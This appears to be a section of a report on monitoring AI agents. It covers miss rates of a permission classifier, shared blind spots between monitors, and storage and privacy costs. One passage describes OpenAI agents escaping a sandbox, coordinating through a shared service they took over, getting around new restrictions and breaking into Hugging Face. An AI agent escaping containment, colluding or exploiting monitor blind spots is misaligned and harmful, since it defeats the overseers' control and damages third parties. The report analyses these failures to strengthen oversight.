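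Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones, so across the whole test a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. The rates varied widely between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of the unsafe actions and only 11% of the safe ones. When the agent was restarting services, auto mode blocked about a third of the safe actions, although repeated attempts at the same command inflated that figure.

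Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. The agent completed 42 tasks (32.8%) safely with it and 38 (29.7%) with no permission checks. There was one run of each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The table compares these results with Anthropic's two earlier ones.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | What counted as dangerous | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions | An employee had refused or flagged the action | 17% |
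| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted commands | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Apollo Research, reported August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, number unpublished | The attack was malicious by design | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions in 128 tasks | The action changed something the user hadn't authorised | 81% |

These results don't contradict one another, and Ji and colleagues say so of their figure and Anthropic's 17%. A command to destroy a database looks dangerous, but a command to cancel a job looks routine unless the reader knows whose job it is, and auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the tool results that might reveal this. The tests also differ in how severe an action must be to count as dangerous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, missing the cancellation of a coworker's minor test job counts the same as missing the deletion of important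 production data.

The share of each kind of case then determines the overall figure. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of plainly dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones. If one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, it misses

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 70% = 13.3%

overall. If half are ambiguous, it misses 38.5%. An operator whose agents do vaguely worded clean-up work on shared systems should therefore expect a rate closer to that of Ji and colleagues than to Apollo's. But their test used simulated systems and the April version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information.

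Outsiders also struggle to test a monitor that its maker doesn't release separately. *Ajar* (2026) had to measure auto mode inside Claude Code, so it could score the monitor only on actions that the agent was willing to propose. Some test cases are missing as a result, and if an agent refuses the most dangerous actions, this kind of test doesn't cover them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Its results therefore describe Anthropic's rules as applied by another company's model, which is not the combination that most customers use.

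### When monitors share blind spots

An operator can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But suppose that 5% of harmful cases are ones that neither monitor can recognise, and that the rest of their errors are independent. Together they then miss

5% + 95% × (5 / 95)² ≈ 5.3%,

so the second monitor removes about half of the misses instead of nine-tenths.

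In tests, different monitors make some of the same errors. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, language models from three companies nearly always repeated the most confident errors of a different kind of judge. Some of this overlap may come from mistaken human labels, which would make correct judges appear to share an error. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people also had more trouble catching the commands that auto mode allowed. Shared errors don't prove that two monitors work the same way, because some cases are hard for both.

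Shared mistakes are a particular concern when a model checks an agent built on the same model. If the model misreads a vague request as permission to delete something, it may misread the request again when it judges the deletion. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named in March as the model for auto mode's classifier. A different Claude model, Opus, labelled the actions as safe or unsafe. A person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

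The labels are therefore probably sound, but the researchers didn't compare classifiers from different companies, so their test can't show how many of the misses came from using the same model twice. Researchers could measure this directly by giving the same recorded actions to several judges and comparing how often each judge misses unsafe actions proposed by its own model with how often it misses those proposed by other models. The evidence that AI judges share errors is much stronger than the evidence on how much a common origin adds to those errors.

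Shared blind spots also spoil a useful way to estimate what nobody caught. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Similarly, if one monitor finds 80 real incidents, another finds 60, and 48 appear in both lists, the estimated total is

80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Together the monitors found 92 of an estimated 100 incidents, so they missed about eight by this estimate. The estimate would still be 100 if there were another 50 incidents that neither monitor could detect. OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, so this method would estimate that it missed none, regardless of how many incidents both the monitor and the employees had missed.

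### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents in training runs leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run.

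On 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the shared service offline. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut down the service, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted access. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents began to get around the new restrictions the next day.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The company began to contain the agents on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had.

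The scale became clear only later, when two employees of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

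Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take more than 580 hours, but someone who read even a few could have learned that the agents were communicating. The records were good enough for investigators to reconstruct much of what happened, but they didn't lead anyone to stop the agents during the attack.

Security tools raised alerts about unusual activity in June and July, but people underestimated it, so this wasn't simply a failure of detection. The June alert probably seemed less serious because an evaluation of hacking skills produces activity that looks like an attack. OpenAI says that incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The case fits a wider pattern in the review by Naveed and colleagues, where the two most frequently reported challenges were finding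 the cause of a problem and gaps in organisation and skills.

Monitoring made some difference, since the alert on 5 July led OpenAI to close one route out of the sandbox. But OpenAI didn't understand how the agents were cooperating, so closing the route delayed them by only a few days. It now plans to monitor agents' reasoning, improve its alerts, automate security testing and centralise incident response. It also says that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement when it already knew the details of the incident. It doesn't show how often those safeguards would miss a new kind of attack, or whether staff would act on the alarm.

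### Computing, storage and privacy

Closer monitoring needs more computing, especially for agents. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every step processes

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 10 million tokens,

or about 100 times as many. Checking after every tenth step cuts this to about one million, but an agent could then take up to ten steps before the monitor examined the first of them. Reusing earlier computation reduces the cost too. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and it has stopped charging many of its customers for them.

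Naveed and colleagues found eight sources that report cost as a challenge and 14 that describe ways to reduce it. The methods include small judges trained to imitate larger ones, simple proxy signals, and sampling rates that change with conditions. The cost of inspecting models' reasoning remains an open problem, which matters for plans like OpenAI's.

Storage costs grow with the number of outputs and how long the operator keeps their traces. If a service produces 1,000 outputs a second and each trace is 20 kilobytes, it generates about 1.7 terabytes a day, or 156 terabytes in 90 days. If the monitor flags 1% of outputs, keeping every flagged trace and a random 1% of the others would reduce the 90-day total to about 3 terabytes. The operator could still use the random traces to audit unflagged cases. But if someone discovers a new kind of fault a month later, 99% of the unflagged examples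 will be gone.

Privacy is harder to protect with technical fixes. Traces can contain medical questions, passwords or a company's source code, and sending them to an outside monitoring service may break the operator's own rules. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, ten sources report privacy and data governance as a challenge, but only six address it. Their solutions, such as access controls and audit records, mostly govern data that the operator has already collected. Recording less personal data and detecting drift without exposing individual records are still open problems.

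Removing names and account numbers before storage helps, but it can hide the fault. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's address, an auditor who sees both addresses blanked out can't tell that anything went wrong. Relying on users who agree to share their data avoids some of these problems, and Anthropic did this when it compared harm in real sessions. But those users may do different work from people who refuse, so a miss rate measured on their sessions may not hold for everyone else.
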